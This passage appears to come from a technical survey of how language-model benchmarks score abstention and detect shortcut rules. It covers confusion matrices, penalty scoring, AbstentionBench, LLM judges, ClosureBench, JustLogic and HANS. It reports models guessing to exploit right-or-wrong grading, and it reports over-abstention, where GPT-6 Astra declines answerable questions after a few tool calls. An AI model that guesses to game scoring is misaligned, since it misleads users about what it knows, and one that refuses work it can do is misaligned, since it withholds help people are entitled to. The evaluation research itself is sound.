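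Prompt wording also matters, but its effects are hard to confine to one class. Ling and colleagues replaced the word "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and models still chose the third option almost as often. They conclude that an extra option is enough to trigger abstention, whatever its meaning. But the instructions still included the possibility that a statement was undetermined or uncertain, so a model could infer what the new word meant. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

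Telling models to use "unknown" less does not reliably fix the problem. Huang and colleagues instructed models in the prompt not to choose it out of doubt about their own reasoning, and Claude still gave it on three quarters of the items. In earlier trials, stronger discouragement did not consistently reduce the number of "unknown" answers, and it sometimes caused new errors on items where "unknown" was correct.

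## Counting abstentions when answers are free text

In the benchmarks above, models mostly chose from a fixed list of labels, so each answer had an obvious column in the confusion matrix. A model that writes its own answer can decline in many ways, such as saying "I don't know" or asking the user a question. Evaluators must therefore decide which responses are abstentions before counting them.

### A table of questions by outcome

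With free-text answers, the rows of the confusion matrix can separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They can't be answer classes, because nearly every question has its own correct answer. The columns record whether the output was correct, wrong, an abstention or unparseable, for example because it broke off before the final answer. Any definite answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, so the unanswerable row has no entries in the correct column.

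In this hypothetical example, Models C and D answer 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions. Model C never abstains.

| Model and questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Unparseable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, answerable | 720 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| C, unanswerable | – | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| D, answerable | 680 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 800 |
| D, unanswerable | – | 50 | 150 | 0 | 200 |

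On answerable questions alone, C scores 90% and D scores 85%. If abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as correct, D leads overall by 83% to 72%. Their overall scores would be equal if one question in 16 were unanswerable.

D abstains on 150 of the 200 unanswerable questions, so its abstention recall is 75%. It abstains 210 times in total, so its abstention precision is 71% (150 of 210). D's answers are also correct more often than C's, at 86% (680 of 790) compared with 72%.

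SQuAD 2.0, a reading test from 2018, is an early example of splitting the score. A system earns credit on an unanswerable question only by abstaining, and the official scoring program reports separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions alongside the total. Readers can therefore see abstention recall directly instead of working out its limits from the total.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

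Many benchmarks contain only answerable questions and give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this teaches models to guess. An answer with probability p of being correct scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being correct is better than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

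Adding unanswerable questions only partly removes the incentive to guess. Suppose a model assigns probability u to a question being unanswerable and probability p to its own answer being correct. If the scorer counts abstention as right on unanswerable questions, abstaining scores u on average and answering scores p, so the model should abstain only when u is greater than p. When the question certainly has an answer but the model is uncertain which answer is correct, u is 0, and a guess with any chance of being right still scores higher on average than abstaining.

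Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the prompt. The prompt gives a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when p is above t. The next table applies the rule to Models C and D, assuming that they give the same answers at every threshold.

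| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 720 | 680 |
| 50% | 1 | 440 | 570 |
| 75% | 3 | −120 | 350 |
| 90% | 9 | −1,800 | −310 |

C leads only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a quarter of a point. At the 90% threshold, both models do worse than one that always abstains, which scores 0. A model that followed the stated threshold would abstain more often as t rose, and Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing results across thresholds to check whether a model does this.

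### Objections to penalty scoring

The choice of threshold is partly arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which varies with the question, the application and the user. They argue that a stated threshold still allows objective grading, even if someone picked it at random. They also acknowledge that three outcomes are too few. A small error receives the same penalty as a serious one, and a hedged answer or a request for clarification does not fit naturally into any of the three.

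Penalty scoring also gives every abstention 0 points, whether or not the question has an answer. D's 150 correct abstentions therefore score the same as its 60 unnecessary ones, and only the two-row table separates them.

Developers who train a model directly on such a score may also find that it learns to abstain every time. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount c in between for a safe fallback, such as abstaining. This is the same rule on a different scale, with c as the threshold t. In one experiment, a small neural network had to reach the goal of a maze or retreat to an easily reached safe square. When c was 0.3 or more, a standard training method soon produced a network that always retreated, even though every maze was solvable. When c was 0.1, the network almost stopped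 retreating.

Standard training on math problems could also produce a language model that always abstained. Arora and colleagues avoided this by changing the quantity that training maximizes. On problems from AIME, a math contest, their most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, and the success rate was only 3.1 points lower than with right-or-wrong rewards. The constant abstention therefore came from how the training method used the reward, and a better method can keep the order of preference behind penalty scoring.

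### Abstention across 20 datasets

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and tests 20 models. A response counts as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, for example by admitting ignorance, adding caveats or pointing out a flaw in the question. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. A good response notes that the dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question doesn't give.

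The datasets cover six situations:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

Recall varied widely across sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, abstained on 79% of questions with unknown answers, 53% of those with false premises and 95% of those with outdated answers. Across models, recall was nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the team had removed all information about the patient.

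Model size made little difference to average recall over the datasets, which was 66% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Further training for step-by-step reasoning had a much larger effect. In the table, DeepSeek R1 Distill is a version of Llama 3.3 with such training, and s1.1 is a version of Qwen2.5. Accuracy covers only questions that have an answer.

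| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Recall fell by 20 percentage points in the first pair and 28 in the second. The average of these is 24 points, which matches the 24% average fall that Kirichenko and colleagues report. Accuracy rose in both pairs, so a benchmark with only answerable questions would have shown an improvement. The result comes from two models, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had nearly the same recall as GPT-4o.

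Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's question. It told models to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or based on a wrong assumption. The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision, so part of the measured failure depends on the instructions. The team doubts that the prompt fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

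### Recognizing that a problem has no solution

The reasoning models in AbstentionBench often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, using math problems that earlier researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. They prompted five reasoning models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information.

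The models failed in two ways. Some invented the missing detail and solved the altered problem. Others kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) without answering, sometimes after noting that information was missing. A scorer who drops unfinished outputs would omit the second kind of failure from the recall calculation.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. The model abstained at one of these points in more than half of the unfinished cases and in a notable share of the cases with invented details. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, models often identified the real flaw. Both results may overstate what the models had recognized on their own, because the interruptions gave them several chances to abstain and the request for an explanation revealed that there was a flaw.

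In a different test, the team trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations, rather than its answers, whether a problem was solvable. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. The activations therefore contained information about solvability, although the classifiers might have partly detected traces of how the problems had been altered.

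Liu and colleagues used these classifiers to monitor the reasoning and encourage abstention when a problem looked unsolvable.

| Model | Abstention recall, before | Abstention recall, after | Answerable accuracy, before | Answerable accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

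The small losses on answerable problems mean the method replaced few correct answers with abstentions. It may have replaced more of the wrong answers, which accuracy would not show.

### When denying the premise counts as abstaining

Whether reasoning reduces abstention can also depend on how the scorer defines abstention. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable questions concern features that the game's wiki documented only after the cutoff date for the pages available to the models. One asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. Qwen3 32B replied that the item was not recognized in the game and so would provide 0 points, but the item exists and provides 4.

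Thakur and colleagues count such a closed-world denial as an error, while Kirichenko and colleagues count correcting a false premise as an abstention. The right treatment depends on whether the model has grounds for the denial. A model has grounds to deny that leopards have wings, but not to deny the existence of an item that may be newer than its information.

Without access to the wiki, switching on reasoning mode significantly lowered abstention recall for 8 of 13 models and raised it for none. This was one of the main findings, but most of the lost abstentions had become denials, and the finding changed when Thakur and colleagues counted denials as abstentions. Not counting denials can't explain the fall in AbstentionBench, which already counted corrections of a premise in the model's favor.

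Giving the models five relevant wiki passages raised average recall from 17.1% to 56.4% under the stricter definition. Letting them request more passages lowered it to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy on answerable questions. Neither newer nor larger models had significantly higher recall.

As on JustLogic, high recall can come with many unnecessary abstentions. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to abstain, reached 89.3% recall when given passages, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. At these rates, about 40% of its abstentions were on unanswerable questions, not far above the 30% expected from abstaining at random.

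Results for some of the newest models also show why both rows are needed. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents on questions about satellite images. Twelve of the questions lacked sufficient evidence, and each model attempted each of these three times, for 36 runs per model. The last column covers recognition questions, on which the benchmark scores abstention as wrong.

| Model | Abstained, insufficient evidence | Abstained, recognition questions |
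|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% |

The first three models score almost the same on the unanswerable questions, but with only 12 of these, the benchmark provides little evidence about small differences in recall. On the recognition questions, Astra usually gave up after two or three tool calls, often without viewing an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test, Astra likewise abstained on 63% of questions whose correct answer was among the options.

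### How a judge's errors change recall

Sorting thousands of free-text responses by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it. AbstentionBench uses Llama 3.1 8B. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the model's decisions with their own labels and found that it recognized 83% of abstentions and that 86% of the responses it called abstentions really were. These figures and its overall accuracy of 88% imply that it recognized about 91% of the responses that were not abstentions.

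Let q₁ be the share of abstentions that the judge recognizes and q₀ the share of other responses that it correctly rejects. If a model's true abstention rate is θ, the rate the judge reports will average

q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ).

With q₁ = 0.83 and q₀ = 0.91, Model D's recall of 75% would appear as 64.5%, and Model C's recall of 0% as 9%. The judge's errors lower high rates and raise low ones, so the gap between the models shrinks from 75 points to 55.5.

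Precision falls more because most questions are answerable, so even a low rate of false alarms adds many abstentions among them. The judge would report about 116 abstentions on D's answerable questions instead of 60, and 129 on the unanswerable ones instead of 150. D's precision would appear to be 53% when it is actually 71%.

These error rates may not apply equally to both rows. If half the questions were answerable and recall were the reported 66%, false alarms on 9% of the answerable questions would limit precision to 88%. Kirichenko and colleagues found precision close to 100% on most datasets, so their judge probably produced fewer false alarms than that. One possible reason is that they chose the responses for their check to include many disagreements between the judge and the gold labels, which would make the check harder than the benchmark.

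Another possible reason is that the judge's prompt includes the gold label for whether the model should abstain. The prompt includes a warning that this label may be wrong, but a judge that relied on it anyway would find too many abstentions on unanswerable questions and too few on answerable ones, which would inflate both recall and precision. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar prompt that includes the label. Judging the same responses again without the label would measure its influence.

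If q₀ and q₁ are known, the formula can be reversed to recover the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

θ = (reported rate + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For Model D, this gives (0.645 + 0.91 − 1) ÷ 0.74, or 75%. Researchers must estimate q₀ and q₁ from human-labeled responses, and errors in those estimates affect the corrected recall. Estimating q₁ at 0.78 instead of 0.83 would raise D's corrected recall to 80%.

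The denominator is the judge's own Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. Using the same estimates for several models also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Kirichenko and colleagues checked their judge on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. If the judge misclassifies reasoning models' answers more often, correcting those models' recall with the same estimates would leave an error in the comparison.

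## Telling the intended answering rule from a substitute

A confusion matrix shows which classes a model gets wrong. It may also suggest why, because different substitute rules produce errors in different cells.

### What each rule does to the matrix

Take the earlier example with 450 true, 450 false and 100 undetermined items. Suppose a model can settle 90% of the true and false items but finds neither a proof nor a disproof for the other 190 items, which include all the undetermined ones. It might answer those 190 in one of four ways:

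- by a closed-world reading, with "false" for a positive statement and "true" for a negated one;
- by defaulting to yes, with "true" every time;
- by guessing in line with the class frequencies, with "true" 45% of the time, "false" 45% and "undetermined" 10%;
- by answering "undetermined" whenever it is unsure.

Each cell in the table gives the number of "true", "false" and "undetermined" answers, in that order. The closed-world figures are based on the assumption that four-fifths of the statements in every class are positive.

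| Rule | True items | False items | Undetermined items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world reading | 414 / 36 / 0 | 9 / 441 / 0 | 20 / 80 / 0 | 85.5% |
| Defaulting to yes | 450 / 0 / 0 | 45 / 405 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 85.5% |
| Class frequencies | 425 / 20 / 5 | 20 / 425 / 5 | 45 / 45 / 10 | 86.0% |
| "Undetermined" when unsure | 405 / 0 / 45 | 0 / 405 / 45 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 91.0% |

Accuracy barely separates a closed-world reader from a model that defaults to yes or one that guesses, but their confusion matrices differ in the row for undetermined items. A closed-world reader never answers "undetermined", and splits these items between "true" and "false" according to how many statements contain a negation. A model that defaults to yes puts too many items in the "true" column, so it has perfect recall on true items but only 76% of its "true" answers are right. A model that guesses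 by frequency sends equal numbers of undetermined items to "true" and "false", because those classes are equally common. A model that answers "undetermined" when unsure has perfect recall on undetermined items but only 53% precision, much like GPT-4o-mini's results on JustLogic.

Model A missed 98 undetermined items, answering "false" on 80 and "true" on 18. Of the four rules, only the closed-world reading fits this split. A model defaulting to yes would have answered "true" on nearly all of them, and one guessing by frequency would almost never produce a split this uneven.

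That doesn't prove that Model A uses it, because rules outside the list also fit. Suppose 80 of the 100 undetermined statements are positive and 20 are negated. A closed-world reader would answer "false" to the positive statements and "true" to the negated ones. A model that ignores negation and is biased toward "false" might give that answer to 64 of the positive statements and 16 of the negated ones. Both give 80 "false" answers, so a matrix that combines positive and negated statements can't distinguish them. A separate matrix for each kind of statement would show the difference.

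A third possibility is that Model A answers "false" whenever a statement contains the word "not". This rule would produce Model A's row if about 80 of the undetermined statements contained that word. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *LAMBADA* that this cue works well on ProofWriter's open-world puzzles once the unknown items are removed, because the remaining statements with "not" were mostly false and the others mostly true.

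Per-class figures can also point to the wrong rule if a reader mistakes precision for recall. *LogicBench* (2024) asks models whether a conclusion follows from a short story and reports an accuracy for each label. For one type of argument, each story has one question whose answer is "yes" and three whose answer is "no". Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 92.3% for "no" and 25.8% for "yes" on one version of these questions. If the figures are recalls, the model rejects most conclusions, whether or not they are valid. If they are precisions, the model defaults to "yes", because its "yes" answers are right about as often as they would be if it said "yes" to every question.

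The same model's "yes" figures for propositional logic are probably precisions, because five of the eight lie between 24.9% and 25.5%. Precision would naturally be about 25% if the model said "yes" nearly every time and a quarter of the correct answers were "yes", whereas recalls this close together would be an odd coincidence. The paper assumes the figures are recalls when it concludes that models do better on questions whose answer is "no", but this model is probably biased toward "yes".

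### How high a substitute can score

An item is diagnostic for a substitute rule if that rule and the intended one give different answers to it. If a share d of a benchmark's items is diagnostic, a model that applies the substitute perfectly gets those wrong and the rest right, so it scores 1 − d. For the closed-world reader that scored 90.0% on the 1,000-item example, d was 10%.

A score above 1 − d therefore rules out perfect and exclusive use of the substitute, but not frequent use. A score below 1 − d is weak evidence either way. For example, models A and B both score 85.7% with d = 10%, but A gets 98% of the diagnostic items wrong and B only 14%.

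The value of d depends on the benchmark as well as the rule. If a benchmark drops its undetermined items, d for the closed-world reading falls to zero and a closed-world reader can score 100%. Dropping these items also strengthened the "not" cue in ProofWriter. Kazemi and colleagues note that keeping them largely removes the cue, because many of them contain "not" and many don't.

An item that separates a substitute from the intended rule may not separate two substitutes from each other. For example, if a positive statement is undetermined, a closed-world reader and a model that prefers "false" both wrongly answer "false". Telling them apart also requires negated statements.

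### The same facts under three rules

Diagnostic items are easy to count in ClosureBench because each scenario appears under the open-world rule, the closed-world rule and the local rule, which closes only the kinds of fact listed in the prompt. In the 128 control scenarios, the answer is the same under all three rules. The premises prove the statement in 64 of these and explicitly deny it in the other 64. In the remaining 192 scenarios, the answer is "unknown" under the open-world rule, "false" under the closed-world rule, and one of those two under the local rule.

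Belardinelli and colleagues give a score of 70.00% for a fixed reading that always treats missing facts as false, and this is enough to work out how the 192 local items divide. That reading gets all 384 control items right, all 192 closed-world items and some number x of the local ones. Setting (576 + x) ÷ 960 equal to 0.70 gives x = 96, so 96 local items have the answer "false" and 96 have "unknown". The published percentages for the local items are consistent with this split, since they match whole numbers of answers over three runs of 96 items. Altogether the benchmark has 192 true, 480 false and 288 unknown items.

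| | Items | Missing facts always false | Missing facts always unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, true | 192 | 100% | 100% |
| Recall, false | 480 | 100% | 40% |
| Recall, unknown | 288 | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 960 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Macro recall | | 66.7% | 80.0% |

Each fixed reading fails its 288 diagnostic items, or 30% of the benchmark, so both score 0.70. They fail on different items but ignore the stated rule equally often. Macro recall is still 13 points higher for the always-unknown reader, because its errors fall in the false class, where it gets the 192 explicit denials right and recall stays above zero.

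The always-unknown reader's matrix also resembles that of a model that reasons correctly but answers "unknown" when unsure, because both label many false items "unknown". A separate matrix for each stated rule would distinguish them. Under the open-world rule, the always-unknown reader makes no mistakes, while the unsure model would also miss some true statements if they were hard to prove.

Belardinelli and colleagues ran six models three times each, and the table gives the averages. "All three right" is the share of the 192 rule-dependent scenarios in which a model answered every version correctly. The last two columns cover only the local rule.

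| Model | Accuracy | All three right | Local, answer "false" | Local, answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

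The most common error is answering "unknown" when the stated rule makes the answer "false". In the local version of the Service F example, the prompt lists deployment approval and permission to go into production as kinds of fact for which the record is complete. The record doesn't show permission and no rule implies it, so the answer is "false", but models often answer "unknown". Unclear wording is unlikely to explain the error, since the prompt states that a missing fact of a listed kind is false even without an explicit denial. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score also suggests that the items are clear enough to solve.

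### What the scenario score adds

Belardinelli and colleagues treat the gap between accuracy and the all-three-right score as the sign that accuracy hides mistakes about missing information, but part of the gap comes from how the two scores are calculated. The all-three-right score excludes the easy control items, and getting three answers right is harder than getting one right, even for a model whose errors have nothing to do with the stated rule.

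DeepSeek V4 Pro got every control scenario right, so all of its roughly 61 errors per run fell on the 576 rule-dependent items, where its accuracy was 89.4%. If those errors were scattered at random, it would get all three versions right in 0.894³, or 71%, of the scenarios, but it did so in 77.4%. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures are 59% expected and 68.8% observed, and for Mistral Medium, 80% and 78.5%. A scenario score well below accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a substitute rule.

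The location of the errors is much better evidence. Mistral Medium made about 42 errors per run, and about 41 of them were on local items whose answer was "false". It made almost no errors on the fully open and fully closed rules, so its difficulty was in applying a partial list. Local items whose answer was "false" also accounted for about 36 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 61 errors and about 48 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 93.

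A model that ignored partial lists and read every local item as open-world would score 90.0% and get all three versions right in half of the 192 scenarios. (The paper also lists a 90% baseline, but it gets no scenario completely right, which doesn't fit this rule.) DeepSeek V4 Flash reaches almost the same accuracy, 90.3%, in a different way. It follows the partial list about half the time and makes 45 errors elsewhere.

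Llama 4 Scout's accuracy of 71.2% is likewise close to the 70.0% of a fixed reading, but neither fixed reading fits its answers. An always-false reader would score 100% on the local closed items and 0% on the local open items, and an always-unknown reader would score the reverse. Scout scored 4.5% and 52.4%. If its wrong answers were always the other of "false" and "unknown", it answered "false" on 47.6% of the open items but only 4.5% of the closed ones, which is the reverse of the stated rule. Each scenario has only one local version, so the open and closed items also differ in content, and the published results don't show whether that difference is the cause.

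Scenario scores are also sensitive to random variation in a model's answers. The main runs used a temperature of 0, which makes answers as repeatable as possible. At a temperature of 1, where sampling is more random, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scenario score fell by 16.3 points, while its accuracy fell by only 3.1. Only about five of its roughly 29 additional errors per run were on local items whose answer was "false", so most of the fall in the scenario score came from other mistakes.

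### A healthy matrix from surface cues

In ClosureBench, a low score on the relevant subset reveals the problem. A substitute rule that relies on surface features of the text can be harder to notice, because its recall may be fairly high for every class.

In JustLogic, the content of uncertain statements is usually missing from the premises. Chen and colleagues built a rule that exploits this by answering "uncertain" when a statement's content is missing. Otherwise, it answers "false" if the statement contains a negation and "true" if it doesn't. Negation helps because the program that generates the puzzles negates a conclusion only 30% of the time. A true statement repeats the conclusion and a false one reverses it, so true statements are usually positive and false ones usually negated.

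Another cue can be used without reading the premises. The program nearly always wraps true and false statements in a phrase such as "The claim that … holds true", but does so for only 37.9% of uncertain ones.

| Rule | Accuracy | Recall, true | Recall, false | Recall, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, from the text alone | 71.8% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 85.3% |
| Word overlap, with the program's own records | 79.6% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 94.6% |
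| Wording of the statement only | 66.4% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 62.1% |

None of these three rules carries out a deduction, but all of them would pass a check for failed classes alone, because each has a recall above 60% on every class. GPT-4o looks worse than any of the rules because it recalls under half of the false items. The version with the program's records, which identify exactly when two sentences express the same proposition, beats seven of the ten models Chen and colleagues tested.

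Chen and colleagues then measured how much the cue had helped the models by re-scoring them on the items that the word-overlap rule gets wrong. Llama3-70B fell from 64.6% to 49.1% and GPT-5.5 from 88.8% to 83.2%, so the gap between them grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points. They conclude that the cue inflates weaker models' scores substantially and the strongest model's very little.

But the re-scored items have a different class mix. The published percentages match a set of 214 items, the ones that the 79.6% version of the rule gets wrong. About 97 of these are true, 97 false and 20 uncertain. Most models do worse on true and false items, so their scores would fall on this subset even if they never used the cue. The last column estimates that effect by applying each model's ordinary recall for each class to the new mix.

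| Model | All items | Items the rule gets wrong | Expected from the class mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 83.2% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 49.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 57.8% | 55.1% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 43.5% | 35.1% |

The class mix alone predicts a gap of 33.9 points between GPT-5.5 and Llama3-70B, almost exactly the gap observed. It also accounts for all of GPT-4o's drop. GPT-4o-mini scored about 8 points higher than expected on items with a misleading cue, which is hard to reconcile with heavy use of the full rule.

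The comparison can't completely rule out that the models rely on the cue, because the cue may have raised their recall on uncertain items. A direct test would measure recall on uncertain statements whose content does appear in the premises. JustLogic's test set has only about 20 uncertain items that the rule gets wrong, too few for a precise estimate, and Chen and colleagues don't score them separately. The program could easily make more by taking a sentence from the premises that they neither prove nor disprove and using it as the statement.

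Human participants scored 77.8% on questions where the rule fails and 73.0% overall, which suggests that they weren't relying on the rule. The study was small, with 126 answers in all, and the 77.8% figure comes from only some of them.

### An earlier case from sentence pairs

The same problem appeared in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. This rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

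They found that MNLI, a widely used training set, did little to discourage this shortcut. Among the pairs where the shortcut applied, 2,158 supported it and 261 contradicted it, so it was right 89% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could learn to label those as contradictions and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a test, HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs covering three versions of the shortcut. Under the first, a sentence implies any sentence made from its words. Under the second, it implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the third, it implies any complete clause or phrase within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". Each version gives the right answer for half of its pairs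 and the wrong answer for the rest.

The four models tested on HANS had all scored well on MNLI. On HANS, they were nearly perfect when the first sentence implied the second, but mostly scored below 10% when it did not. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of the items, so a model that always followed it would score 50%, the same as random guessing. Overall accuracy alone could have suggested that the models were guessing, but the split by label shows that they answered "yes" almost every time.

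The shortcut still doesn't describe every answer. BERT, the strongest of the four models, correctly rejected 39% of the pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of the pairs that swapped subject and object. It rejected 49% of the pairs whose second sentence was the "if" clause of the first, but none of those whose second sentence was the main clause. These results suggest a mixture of rules, or one rule with exceptions that McCoy and colleagues hadn't included in their hypothesis.

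HANS also can't show how the models handled undetermined pairs in particular. MNLI has separate labels for contradiction and neutral, but McCoy and colleagues merged them because they were often hard to tell apart in the HANS sentences. A model could therefore confuse "false" with "undetermined" on every pair without lowering its score.

### Asking about a statement and its negation

Paired items can distinguish several candidate rules at once. Suppose the premises neither prove nor disprove a positive statement, and the model must judge the statement and its negation in separate prompts.

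| Rule | Answer to the statement | Answer to its negation |
|---|---|---|
| Intended open-world rule | undetermined | undetermined |
| Closed-world reading | false | true |
| Defaulting to yes | true | true |
| Defaulting to no | false | false |
| "Not" means false | true | false |
| "Undetermined" when unsure | undetermined | undetermined |

A closed-world reader and a model that always prefers "false" give the same answer to the positive statement but different answers to its negation. Scoring both answers together also prevents a model from earning half the credit by luck or habit.

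However, the pair doesn't catch a model that answers "undetermined" when its confidence is low. Catching it takes a second kind of pair, with one true statement, one false statement and a long proof. The intended rule gives one "true" and one "false", while the low-confidence model still answers "undetermined" twice. Huang and colleagues used statements and their negations to improve models' answers on FOLIO, and counting the combinations of answers would also help diagnose the rule that produced them.

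Pairs can miss a model that checks only whether the statement's words occur in the premises. Such a model could pass most undetermined pairs in JustLogic, because adding "not" to the statement doesn't bring the missing words into the premises. The undetermined pairs should therefore use words that the premises contain.

### Changing the stated rule

ClosureBench keeps the facts fixed and changes the rule, which tests whether the instruction affects the answer. This exposes any model that treats missing facts the same way under every rule. But the prompts also name each rule, for example "Closed-world assumption", and a model might respond to the name rather than to the list of complete facts. Mistral Medium's results would fit that explanation, since it did well when the name alone determined the answer and badly when the answer depended on the list. Prompts that give the list without the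 name would test this explanation.

An extension called ClosureShift changes the rule during a three-turn conversation. In the first turn, no kind of fact is complete, so the answer is "unknown". In the second, every kind is complete, so the answer becomes "false". In the third, the list of complete kinds shrinks. The list still covers the statement in half of the 100 conversations, so the answer should stay "false". In the other half it no longer does, so the answer should return to "unknown".

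A model that returned to "unknown" whenever the list shrank would get half of the conversations completely right. Llama 4 Scout got 50.0% completely right, and it went back to "unknown" in 97% of the cases where "false" should have remained. The match with this substitute rule is persuasive because both the total score and the location of the errors fit it. Mistral Small wrongly went back to "unknown" in 79% of such cases, Mistral Medium in 33% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4%.

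A rule identified in one format may not carry over to the same kind of question in another. In the main test, DeepSeek V4 Flash never treated an open absence as closed under the local rule. In an extension called SourceScope, the evidence comes from two sources, one complete for certain kinds of fact and one partial. There the model treated an open absence as closed in 29.7% of cases. The opposite mistake, which was its main error in the main test, occurred in only 4.7%.

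Belardinelli and colleagues also generated all their scenarios from templates and didn't test natural paraphrases. A model could score well by learning the templates and still misread a missing entry in an ordinary report.

### Removing or swapping the premises

A model that scores above chance without seeing the premises must be using something other than deduction. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the questions and answer options from several benchmarks. It scored 52.1% on LogiQA 2.0, where chance is 25%, and 40.0% on FOLIO, where chance is 33.3%. On JustLogic it scored 33.7%, almost exactly chance.

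That result shows that general knowledge is little help on JustLogic, but the statements still contain a clue to the answer. A simple classifier trained on the statements alone reached 63.2%. GPT-4 was given only a few examples, meant to show the answer format, while the classifier could learn from the whole training set that uncertain statements are worded differently. The classifier's score shows that the cue exists, but not that any language model uses it.

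Swapping in another puzzle's premises makes "uncertain" the correct answer, but the word-overlap rule will nearly always give that answer too, because the statement's content no longer appears in the premises. GPT-4o-mini answered "uncertain" every time after the swap, which could come from sound reasoning, the word-overlap rule or the model's known preference for that answer. Llama3-8B, which has less of that preference, matched 37.0% of the original labels after the swap, close to the 35.0% it would have matched by always answering "uncertain".

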